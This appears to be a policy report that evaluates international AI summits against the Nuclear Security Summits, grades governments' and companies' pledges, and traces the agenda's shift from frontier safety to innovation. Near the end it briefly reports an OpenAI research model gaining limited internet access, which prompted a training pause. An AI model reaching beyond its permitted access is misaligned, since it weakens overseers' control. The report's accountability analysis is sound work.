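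Much of the work had also begun before the summits. The United States started helping other countries remove and guard nuclear material after the Soviet Union broke up, and expanded these programmes after the attacks of September 2001. Germany had been returning highly enriched uranium since 1996, according to the White House's *Removal of HEU and plutonium from Germany*. Argentina announced in 2016 that it had none left, having just dealt with the last 4 kilograms or so. The White House's *Downblending in Argentina* records that Argentina and the United States had already removed more than 40 kilograms.

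Davenport lists 14 countries that got rid of their last highly enriched uranium between December 2010 and August 2017, which allows a rough test of the summits' influence. Nine took part in the summits, but Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan did not. The existing programmes could evidently remove a country's highly enriched uranium without a public promise by its leader, although the summits may have brought those programmes more money and attention. Cann and colleagues think the summits sped up removals that countries had long planned, because leaders wanted to finish before they next met, and the timing of Ukraine's removal fits this explanation.

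The case for the summits' influence is stronger for the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. The original 1979 treaty set security rules only for material in international transport. In 2005 governments agreed an amendment that also covers storage, use and transport within a country, but few had ratified it when Obama spoke in Prague. Ratifications rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016, and the amendment entered into force on 8 May 2016.

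Only 18 of the 53 summit participants had ratified it before the first summit, and about 30 of the other 35 did so during the series. Roughly 50 countries outside the summits also ratified it, a much smaller share of those eligible. The participants had more nuclear material and so more reason to ratify, but NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* also credits them with persuading other countries.

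### Military material and Russia's absence

By early 2016, participants had recovered or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, less than a tenth of one percent of the world's roughly 2,000 tonnes. Risk probably fell by a larger share, because participants emptied many sites that thieves might have targeted.

The summits hardly dealt with the 83% of the world's weapons-usable material that, by NTI's figure, belonged to military programmes. The White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016) merely reaffirmed that each state was responsible for securing its own material, including material in weapons. NTI had proposed a joint statement in which countries with military material would describe how they were improving its security, but several refused to sign even that. The summits' narrow goal had made agreement easier partly because it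 left out the material that governments least wanted to discuss.

Russia was the only invited country to stay away in 2016. After its relations with the United States collapsed over Ukraine in 2014, it ended bilateral cooperation on nuclear security and openly criticised the last summit. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit* argues that the series' close link to Washington made it vulnerable to such quarrels. American officials had offered Russia the chance to host the second summit, but Russia did not host it. Russia did not reject all cooperation on the subject, and remained co-chair, with the United States, of the 86-country Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism.

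### The planned ending

Leaders agreed in advance that the 2016 summit would be the last in this format. To continue the work, they adopted action plans for five existing bodies: the UN, the IAEA, Interpol, the Global Initiative, and the Global Partnership, a group of countries that funds work against weapons of mass destruction. About 40 countries also formed a Nuclear Security Contact Group, in which the sherpas and other officials would meet every year to follow up on the pledges. Countries that had never attended a summit could join.

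The handover worked only in part. According to Davenport, Interpol took significant steps to help countries fight nuclear smuggling, but the UN plan led to relatively little. The IAEA had limited money and other priorities, and many of its members resented the summits. Rafael Grossi, then a senior IAEA official, said in 2016 that those left out objected to instructions "from a club of 53 nations". The IAEA opened 11 gift baskets to all its members, but by mid-2021 ten had gained only one to three new countries each. The eleventh, the Contact Group, gained eight, five of which had not taken part in the summits.

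The action plans preserved the tasks but did not keep the pressure on leaders. The United States tried to continue the house gifts at the IAEA's ministerial conferences, but few countries followed. By 2018, Holgate found that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised.

NTI had already seen progress slow in the last two years of the summits. In 2023 the median score on its security index for countries with weapons-usable material fell for the first time, by 2.5 points, according to NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*. NTI's *What the data shows*, on the 2026 index, reports that the American score fell by 10 points and the Russian score by seven. Since 2023 Russia has also produced 4,000 kilograms of new weapons-usable material, more than twice what the summit countries had got rid of by early 2016. The end of the summits doesn't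 explain all of this, as NTI also blames American executive orders of 2025 that weakened the independence of the country's nuclear regulator.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests looking to nuclear history for a model for a new forum on AI risk if the current summits fail. The Nuclear Security Summits are an obvious model, but they had several advantages that the AI summits lack.

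Inspectors can weigh uranium, and once a ship has taken it away, the country no longer has it. A developer can copy an AI model quickly, so deleting one copy achieves little if others remain. The most advanced models also keep changing, while highly enriched uranium stays dangerous for longer than any summit series will last. No AI summit can therefore announce that a country is free of dangerous models. But many house gifts did not involve moving material. Countries passed laws, opened training centres and invited reviewers. Governments could make similar promises about AI, such as requiring AI companies to report serious incidents by a certain date or letting foreign experts review a national testing institute.

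**Governments controlled the nuclear material.** They owned much of it or licensed the organisations that held it, so a president could promise to send it abroad. A head of government can't promise that a private company will withhold a model unless the law gives the government that power. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which resemble a gift basket with a deadline, partly solved this problem. But participants in the nuclear summits reported back to the leaders who had heard their promises, and the AI companies did not do this in Paris. The Swiss hosts could give companies time on the programme to report.

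**An agency for nuclear security already existed.** The IAEA had written guidance and was sending review missions before the first summit. No international agency has a comparable role for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes creating one and using the AI summits to develop the safeguards it would need. It also says Anne Bouverot wanted the Paris summit to launch a World AI Organization with binding standards, which did not happen. A new agency might help, but the IAEA's difficulties after 2016 suggest the agency would still need money and leaders' attention.

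The United States sponsored the nuclear summits throughout, hosting the first and last, and Obama was president for all of them. This kept the goal stable, although CSIS thinks Washington should have given South Korea and the Netherlands more freedom as hosts. The AI summits have changed subject with each host. However, they have continued through changes of government in London and Washington, while the nuclear series ended in Obama's last year in office. Some proposals would create a small permanent staff to provide similar continuity without a dominant country.

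The gift basket is probably the easiest device to transfer to AI summits, because it does not depend on the size of the summit. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argued during the New Delhi summit that smaller and regional gatherings were more likely to produce solutions. A gift basket lets a small group work within a large summit. CSIS believes that the nuclear summits could have invited more countries without weakening the pledges.

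A group of countries can work on an issue without the host's leadership. Indonesia never hosted a nuclear summit, but in 2012 it led a group of 18 countries that agreed to draw up a guide to national legislation on nuclear security. Britain or South Korea could lead a similar group on thresholds for severe AI risks and report on its progress in Geneva and then in the United Arab Emirates, whatever themes the hosts choose.

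## Checking whether the commitments were kept

At the nuclear summits, more than 90% of governments reported on their own promises. No AI summit has had a system for such reporting, and no host keeps an official record of what governments and companies promised. Non-profits and academics have done most of the checking and have focused on the companies.

### A procedure for judging a pledge

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, offers a good model for checking commitments. It scores 16 companies on an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that AI companies began making to the White House in 2023 on matters such as testing and the security of model weights. The researchers split the text into 30 excerpts, turned each into a yes-or-no question, and looked for answers in what the companies themselves had published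 by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

Anyone can judge a summit pledge in much the same way:

1. Quote the pledge from the agreed text, because press releases tend to improve on it, as the UK government's did after the Seoul summit.
2. Name who owes the action.
3. Find the date, or note that there isn't one.
4. Decide what would count as fulfilment before looking at the evidence. Afterwards it is too easy to pick a test that gives the expected answer.
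5. Look first for the promised document or action, then for outside checks, and only then for the word of the company or government concerned.
6. Choose a grade.

A pledge is "kept" if everyone who made it did what they promised by the deadline. It is "partly kept" if only some of them did, or if they did it late or incompletely, and "broken" if the deadline passed and none of them did any of it. It is "uncheckable" if vague wording or secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether it was kept.

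Wang and colleagues had no separate grade for commitments they couldn't check, so a company that published nothing scored zero. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of them may protect their weights well but keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves.

The table gives the grades as of early December 2026. Some New Delhi pledges are marked "too early" because they are less than a year old and have no deadline.

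| Pledge | Who owed it | Due | What would count as kept | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | 20 AI companies | Paris summit, February 2025 | A public document on severe risks from each company | Partly kept |
| Stop work on a model if its risk stays above the threshold (Seoul) | The same 20 companies | None | A published rule to stop, still in force | Partly kept |
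| Develop proposals on severe-risk thresholds (Seoul) | 27 governments and the EU | Paris summit | A joint published proposal | Broken |
| Test new models before release (Bletchley Park) | Ten governments, the EU and AI companies | None | Outside tests of each major new model | Partly kept |
| Produce a scientific report (Bletchley Park) | Britain, with other governments' support | Paris summit | A full edition on time | Kept |
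| Work together on later editions (Seoul) | 27 governments and the EU | None | Continued support from all of them | Partly kept |
| Give $400 million to Current AI (Paris) | France, foundations and companies | None | Payments that match each donor's pledge | Uncheckable |
| Invest €109 billion in France and €200 billion across the EU (Paris) | Private investors, the Emirates and the EU | No common date | Spending, project by project | Uncheckable |
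| Run the Impact Commons and Trusted AI Commons (New Delhi) | No named government | None | Collections that someone keeps up to date | Uncheckable |
| Publish statistics on AI use (New Delhi) | 13 AI companies | None | New figures from each company | Too early |
| Test models in more languages (New Delhi) | The same 13 companies | None | Published results by language | Too early |

### Which companies published a safety framework

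The Seoul company pledge is the easiest to check, most obviously by seeing whether each of the 20 signatories had published online a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened.

METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed 12 companies with a published framework in December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six others had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

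IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. IBM had summarised its existing rules for AI without writing a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on products such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as having broken the pledge, bringing its total to eight of the 20 companies. This is fair, since neither document does what the pledge describes.

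The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that two of the missing companies, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework. For the other four, the latest evidence is the December 2025 list, so any of them may have published one since. Some may also no longer build frontier models, but the pledge makes no exception for companies that stop.

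Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises developers who let anyone download their models, and that Mistral's customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. This may be a reason to write a different kind of framework, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published one. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies with the riskiest models give regulators a framework, so regulators may have one from Mistral that the public cannot see.

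A company can act cautiously without a framework, as Z.ai did in August 2026 when it delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly done this. Z.ai has not published a rule for such decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether it would do the same next time.

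Not all 12 frameworks were ready on time. METR (2025) listed xAI's as a draft in its March 2025 comparison, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) dates the later version to 20 August, six months after the deadline. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter test just after the Paris summit and found that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, had missed at least one part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). METR's list includes Meta's framework, so the two groups disagree about what the promise required.

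### What the frameworks contain

In the Seoul text, companies promised frameworks that include thresholds and a rule for stopping. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, but some of these frameworks have no capability thresholds. Only six have capability thresholds and both kinds of halting conditions: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

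Amazon and xAI say when they would hold back a model's release but not when they would stop developing it. Nvidia says when it would stop development but not when it would hold back a release. Naver has no capability thresholds, though the Seoul text also allows other kinds of threshold. Cohere's framework has none of the three elements. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, which are real harms but mostly not the catastrophes that worried the governments in Seoul.

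On this evidence, 30% of the companies kept the pledge if a framework must have all three elements, 60% if any published framework on METR's list counts, and 70% if IBM's and Samsung's documents count too. Because the result depends on the test, assessors should choose the test before they look at the evidence.

Companies did better on other points. All 12 frameworks describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. All except Naver's cover the security of model weights.

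The companies also promised to assign roles and resources for carrying out their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found the largest gap between good and typical practice here. A framework that combined the best features of all 12 would score 75% on governance, but the median framework scored 20%. Only Anthropic described a post similar to an executive risk officer, and seven companies had no role for internal auditors. Companies in finance and other risky industries have had such arrangements for years, so the newness of AI does little to excuse these gaps.

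Outsiders also need to know who makes the final decision about releasing a model. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's safety advisory group. The institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent. Either company could follow its framework and still release a model that its safety staff opposed.

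### Late safety reports and weaker limits

In March 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public but published a safety report only some weeks later. The delay prompted the letter from British lawmakers that August. The Seoul text requires the tests before release but sets no deadline for the public report on what a model can and cannot do. Google may therefore have done all the tests on time, but nobody outside the company could check this when the model came out.

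OpenAI's refusal to publish a report on GPT-4.1 is also hard to grade, because the commitments cover only models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. A company can therefore release a slightly weaker model and argue that the commitments don't cover it, even if millions of people use it.

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. In some cases, whether they pause now depends on what competitors do. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had all three elements in 2025. The institute did not assess the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

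It is debatable whether this breaks the Seoul pledge. In AGORA's copy of the text, the clause that lets companies change their approach covers all eight commitments, so a company could apply it even to the promise not to develop a dangerous model. But that reading would let a company drop the promise whenever keeping it became expensive, which is surely not what the governments thought they had obtained. "Partly kept" seems right, since the frameworks are still public but their strictest rule is weaker.

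Anthropic at least explained its change. Stelling and colleagues found other revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification. Those are clearer breaches, because the text requires a justification. Anyone who checks a framework should also record its version number, because five of the nine versions of Anthropic's policy on METR's list have come out since February 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a joint pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. They would stop only if leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of them has defined what would start or end such a pause. No single company can break a promise of this kind, so reviewers cannot grade companies on whether they kept it.

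### Where the law now requires a framework

Like California's law, the EU's code of practice now calls for a framework, which signatories give to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies have good reason to sign, because regulators then presume they comply with the relevant parts of the AI Act, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

The legal rules are more specific than the Seoul text. The EU code, as quoted by METR, requires companies to define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached. This prevents a company from waiting until a model has passed one danger point before deciding where the next one lies. The legal rules also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which the Seoul companies never accepted. Developers have 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and both states require a warning within 24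 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows two to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is.

These rules mostly apply to companies that had already published something. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU code, and xAI has signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, though the AI Act still applies to it in Europe. Of the six companies with no framework, three are Chinese and one is Emirati. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese law requires companies to report certain incidents to the authorities, but this requirement covers unlawful content rather than severe risks.

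A legal duty to publish a framework also makes a new one weaker evidence that the summit influenced the company. If MiniMax published a framework so that it could sell its models in California, it would fulfill its Seoul pledge, but mainly because of the law.

### What the governments delivered

The governments' record is worse than the companies' on the one promise that both made with the same deadline. No joint proposal on severe-risk thresholds seems to have appeared by the Paris summit or since. The governments gave a date and told the public that they had agreed to do the work, so it seems fair to call the promise broken, though that may sound harsh for what ministers called an ambition. The EU later wrote rules on risk levels into its own code, which helps in Europe but is not the shared approach that 27 countries and the EU intended.

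Governments and companies have done part of what they agreed at Bletchley Park on **testing before release**. The British institute has tested major models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so such testing is feasible. But ministers won't say which developers gave early access, and no government publishes a list of the models released without an outside test. Testing also varies between companies. In the Future of Life Institute's index, which grades internal and external testing together, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI received a C+ for assessing risks. xAI and Mistral, which also joined the Bletchley Park talks on testing, received a D- and an F respectively.

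Most governments could not do this testing themselves and had to take someone else's word that a model was safe. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, examined how ready 24 countries were in August 2026 to manage frontier AI. Most had set up suitable institutions but were weaker on technical evaluation and on checking that companies comply. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relies on public information and may miss work that governments keep secret.

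The funds pledged at the Paris summit can't be checked because the donors and investors never published a common schedule. Without a breakdown of Current AI's $400 million, nobody can match payments to pledges. Checking the French and EU investment totals would mean following each project from the announcement to the building permit and the first spending.

The New Delhi commons fail at the second step of the procedure because no government promised to maintain them. Counting the entries added to the Impact Commons or updated since February 2026 would be a useful check before the Geneva summit.

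The 13 companies that made the New Delhi commitments promised to deliver something, but they set no deadline. Anyone checking on them should record now what each company had published before the summit. Anthropic was already releasing statistics on how people use its models, so another release in the same form would keep the pledge without showing that the summit had changed anything. A first set of figures from a company that had never published any would be better evidence of the summit's effect.

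### The editions of the International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park is the best-kept promise of the series. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition, by 96 experts, came out on 29 January 2025, before the Paris summit. The field then moved so fast that the writers published two updates within a year, one in October 2025 on what new models could do and another on 25 November on technical safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025). The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

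More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, and 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including Britain, China and the EU. American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final text, as Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, confirmed. The American commerce department, which had backed the 2025 edition, gave no explanation. The United States may have disliked the findings, or it may have been withdrawing from international projects in general, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

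In Seoul, ministers including the American representative resolved to work together on future editions of the report. That pledge has been only partly kept, because the United States no longer backs the report. The practical damage is limited, since the writers don't need American approval and can still use American research. But the report was meant to give governments a common set of facts, and losing the backing of the country with most of the leading developers gives any government that wants to dismiss a finding an easy excuse.

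### What the evidence cannot settle

The dates when companies published their safety policies are the best evidence that the Seoul pledge made a difference, though a kept promise doesn't prove that a summit caused it. Three of the companies had a policy before the summit, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) still counted only four companies with one that September. There were 12 by March 2025, including xAI's draft, and still 12 in December. Eight companies published in the half-year around the deadline and none in the next nine months, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

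Companies may have published their frameworks for other reasons. Those that already planned to publish were probably more willing to sign, and some may have been preparing for the EU's rules. A comparison with companies that didn't sign would help, but there are few of them. Among Chinese developers, signing made no visible difference. Zhipu signed and has no framework, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, have none either.

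Companies repeat the commitments' vague wording in their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major decisions like a pause. A checker can confirm that a framework exists but not that the company has followed it, since almost any decision would be consistent with the text.

The groups checking the commitments also have their own views. METR introduced the idea of these safety policies in 2023, so it has an interest in their success. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against advanced AI that nobody can control, and Axios points out that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Zeng Yi, also co-led the World Internet Conference's work. Their findings may still be right, and most of the facts are easy to confirm, but letter grades depend more on judgement than a list of published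 documents does. Some of the evidence also comes from the companies. For example, the institute's statement that Anthropic has put most of its framework into practice is based on Anthropic's answers to a survey.

The World Internet Conference wants countries to coordinate their checks so that safety commitments can be "checked, compared and tracked over time". Its contributors include staff of MiniMax, although the company had not published the framework it promised. Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy. Six months after making a commitment, companies would report what they have done and what they would not have done without it.

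Switzerland could start with the Seoul pledge by writing to all 20 companies in early 2027 and asking each for a link to its current framework, the date of each revision and the reason for every limit it has relaxed. It could then publish the answers before the Geneva summit, leaving a blank next to the name of any company that did not reply.

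## Explaining the move from frontier safety to innovation and impact

Almost all the summits' promises about severe risks from AI were made at Bletchley Park and Seoul. By 2026, governments were using the summits mainly to discuss how to spread the benefits of AI.

### Counting the words

The table shows how often six words appear in the main declaration of each summit, with the rate per 1,000 words in brackets. The counts exclude titles, headings and lists of signatories. "Risk" includes "risks" and compounds such as "risk-based". The texts are the versions published by the UK government for Bletchley Park and Seoul (*Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, 2024), the Prime Minister of Canada for Paris, and India's Ministry of External Affairs for New Delhi.

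| | Bletchley Park | Seoul (leaders) | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate length in words | 1,135 | 680 | 800 | 890 |
| Safety | 12 (10.6) | 8 (11.8) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| Risk | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| Frontier | 8 (7.0) | 2 (2.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Innovation | 2 (1.8) | 3 (4.4) | 3 (3.8) | 3 (3.4) |
| Inclusive | 6 (5.3) | 2 (2.9) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| Development | 5 (4.4) | 7 (10.3) | 8 (10.0) | 11 (12.4) |

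Relative to the length of the texts, "safety" was slightly more common in Seoul than at Bletchley Park, while "risk" became almost two thirds less common. Both words then declined sharply in Paris and disappeared in New Delhi. "Innovation" has hardly become more common since Seoul, so the change is mainly that governments stopped writing about danger.

"Development" is a poor measure because it has several meanings. One of the uses in Seoul and one in Paris are part of the OECD's full name. Only one of the 11 uses in New Delhi refers to economic and social development, and most of the others concern topics such as workforce training and research. India also expressed inclusion in other words, using "access" six times.

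The choice of text also affects the count. In Seoul, ministers issued a longer statement the day after the leaders' declaration. That statement, reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, uses "risk" more than 20 times and names weapons and loss of control. Counting only the leaders' words therefore makes the decline appear to start earlier than it did. In Paris, the count overstates the text's attention to safety, because two of the four uses of "safety" refer to earlier summits.

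Velasco and colleagues describe three possible scopes for the series and match each to a summit: the safety of advanced AI (Bletchley Park), the safety and opportunities of advanced AI (Seoul), and advanced AI together with other topics (Paris). The New Delhi Declaration fits none of them because governments dropped advanced AI altogether.

### France changed course before the American election

The shift began before Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024. On 21 May 2024, the leaders in Seoul, including the American representative, said they looked forward to the "AI Action Summit", so France had already dropped "safety" from the name while Joe Biden was president and running for re-election. Groups had been working on the summit's five tracks since June, according to a French note to the Council of the European Union dated 26 November 2024.

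In July, Anne Bouverot told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that the main result she wanted was on public-interest AI. She added that nobody knew who would win the American election. Five days later, Pouget (2024) observed in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France had already made frontier risks a lower priority.

The election probably did deepen the shift. The best evidence in the New Delhi Declaration is that it omits "inclusive", a word that suited India's aims well but that American officials had reportedly disliked in Paris. The absence of "safety" is weaker evidence, because India might have played it down under any American president. In December 2023, a month after Bletchley Park, ministers from 29 countries met in New Delhi under the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. According to *AI Safety* (2024), a critical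 essay, their declaration was more favourable to innovation than the British one, although "safe" was still the first adjective they used for the AI they wanted. India hosted that meeting too, but 29 governments agreed the text, so it is only slight evidence of India's own preferences.

### What the hosts wanted

Of the possible explanations, the hosts' interests best fit the timing of the move. In Seoul, President Yoon proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as the three values for AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). France's AI commission, which Bouverot co-chaired, set out the country's interests in a report that the French government received in March 2024. The commission wanted €5 billion of public investment a year for five years to make France a leading AI country. It also proposed an international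 fund for public-interest AI, similar to the foundation that donors launched in Paris.

According to Pouget, the commission distrusted talk of frontier risk because it thought such warnings could justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI in the hands of the dominant American companies. One example was a Biden order requiring American computing providers to report foreigners who trained powerful models on their machines. The official reason was the danger of the models, but the commission saw an attempt to slow foreign competitors and make economic espionage easier. JD Vance later made a similar complaint about rules that protect incumbents, though France was worried specifically about American incumbents.

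Britain's priorities had also changed. Ritchie and colleagues quote Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, who wrote in January 2025 that Britain should lead in seizing the opportunities of AI "as we have done on AI safety". This was a new government's growth policy, and it suggests that safety might have lost ground even if Britain had hosted again.

Economic rivalry strengthened these interests. DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025) found more competition than coordination in Paris and noted that safety was left to side events. But the United States and China were already in conflict over chips when they endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Rivalry seems to push safety aside mainly when a host thinks safety rules would hold back its own companies.

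Companies had an early chance to influence France. *Introduction to French AI Policy*, written in mid-2024 by someone who had worked with the French government, lists the commission's notable members, including scientists from Google and Meta, Mistral AI founder Arthur Mensch, and former minister Cédric O, who had invested in Mistral. Mensch and Meta's Yann LeCun were well-known sceptics of catastrophic risk. The list shows that companies had access, but not that they put pressure on the summit's agenda. Companies also disagreed among themselves, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all endorsed the 2023 statement on extinction. A new host government can listen to different companies, so corporate influence is hard to separate from the hosts' own interests.

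*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk about the technology, attributes the shift to a combination of technological, commercial and political forces. That is probably right, but it doesn't help much in deciding which mattered most.

### Doubts about catastrophe

The ministers' statement in Seoul suggests that governments in general were still worried about a catastrophe in May 2024. The focus changed because the next summit passed to people who had never been as worried as the British organisers.

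According to *Introduction to French AI Policy*, the French commission compared fears of AI with earlier fears of electricity and trains. None of the summit's envoys seemed to expect a catastrophe in the coming years. The post suggests this was because hardly anyone in France had made the opposite case, and it estimates the country's AI safety community at about 20 people. Bouverot also objected on practical grounds. She asked on the podcast what testing or frontier models meant "for citizens around the world", and said she would rather talk about detecting cancer or changing education.

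### More countries and specialist bodies

CSIS thought that bringing more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries to Paris made agreement much harder. This might explain a vague text, but not why France left out risks that 27 countries had agreed on in Seoul.

The organizers may still have chosen the agenda partly to attract more countries. Bouverot said that wherever she went, people asked for access to computing power, data and training. Pouget thought that many countries were most afraid of missing out on AI, so an agenda of openness and innovation would appeal to them more than one about future risks.

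Leaders may also have felt free to change the subject because specialists had taken over the safety work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with members from nine countries and the European Commission. Work on the French tracks had started five months earlier, but leaders had already proposed the network in Seoul, and Bouverot mentioned it in July when the podcast's host asked about testing. The network may have made the change easier, but it could not replace the summits, because its technical staff could not decide for governments how much risk is acceptable.

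### Renaming the safety institutes

Within ten months of the Paris summit, the British institute, the American institute and the international network had all dropped "safety" from their names. The official reasons and the bodies' later work provide mixed evidence that governments had lost interest in safety, though the name changes alone seem to be strong evidence of it.

On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, Kyle announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Kyle added in a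 letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee (UK government, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025) that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and told MPs that these were the priorities its staff had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). That is only partly accurate. When the institute opened in 2023, the government planned for it to examine bias and effects on democracy as well, but ministers now said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They had narrowed its work towards severe risks. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come "from the models themselves". The OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026) still describes the institute as working on both safety and security.

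The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would keep testing models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

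Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. Each is right about part of the centre's work. The centre continued to test for weapons and cyberattack risks, but it also defends American companies against foreign rules, which has nothing to do with safety. The focus on demonstrable risks also suits loss of control poorly, because loss of control may be hard to demonstrate before it happens.

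In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Members have since met in Seoul to work on common testing methods, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

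All three changes came after France had set its agenda, so they cannot have caused the original shift. They suggest that "safety" had become an awkward word by 2025, but that much of the work continued under other names. The New Delhi Declaration can't be defended in the same way, because governments named no severe danger in it under any heading.

### A lost purpose or a narrow start corrected

Critics who think the series abandoned its purpose can cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments resolved to address frontier risks through various forums, "including future international AI Safety Summits". France and India both endorsed the declaration. It did not bind them when they became hosts, but their endorsement makes it harder to argue that frontier safety was only Britain's concern.

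Supporters of the change think Britain started too narrowly. A member of the French steering committee, writing for the Partnership on AI, praised the AI Action Summit for widening the discussion and collecting a broad range of advice. The French organisers denied that they had abandoned safety. In the summit's press kit, they called safety and security "central to trust", which they considered necessary for public-interest AI.

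If the later hosts were correcting a narrow start, we would expect them to have done more about the harms that critics raised in 2023, such as discrimination and intrusive surveillance. France did some of this at the Paris summit, where governments called for reflection on human rights, gender equality and consumer protection, and set up work on jobs and energy. India made progress on access to AI. But the New Delhi Declaration neglects the critics' concerns as well as Britain's. It does not mention bias, privacy, fairness or human rights, all of which are in the Bletchley Declaration.

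Widening the agenda was reasonable, but it did not require removing severe risks. In 2024, Pouget had warned France against simply denying the British view of risk, and advised it to offer its own plan for dangers that more countries recognised, including concentrated power, lost jobs and disappearing languages. Paris took up some of these subjects but did not keep the older ones.

### Severe risk in 2026 and the agenda for Geneva

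After the New Delhi summit, severe risk became a political issue again, mostly outside the summit series. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November, Burnham appealed for human control of AI.

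Judging India's declaration by later events would be unfair. Switzerland has had more warning. Its government set the direction for Geneva on 12 August, after the restriction of Mythos but before the OpenAI pause and Burnham's appeal. It can still respond to those later events in the Geneva text, which governments have yet to agree on.

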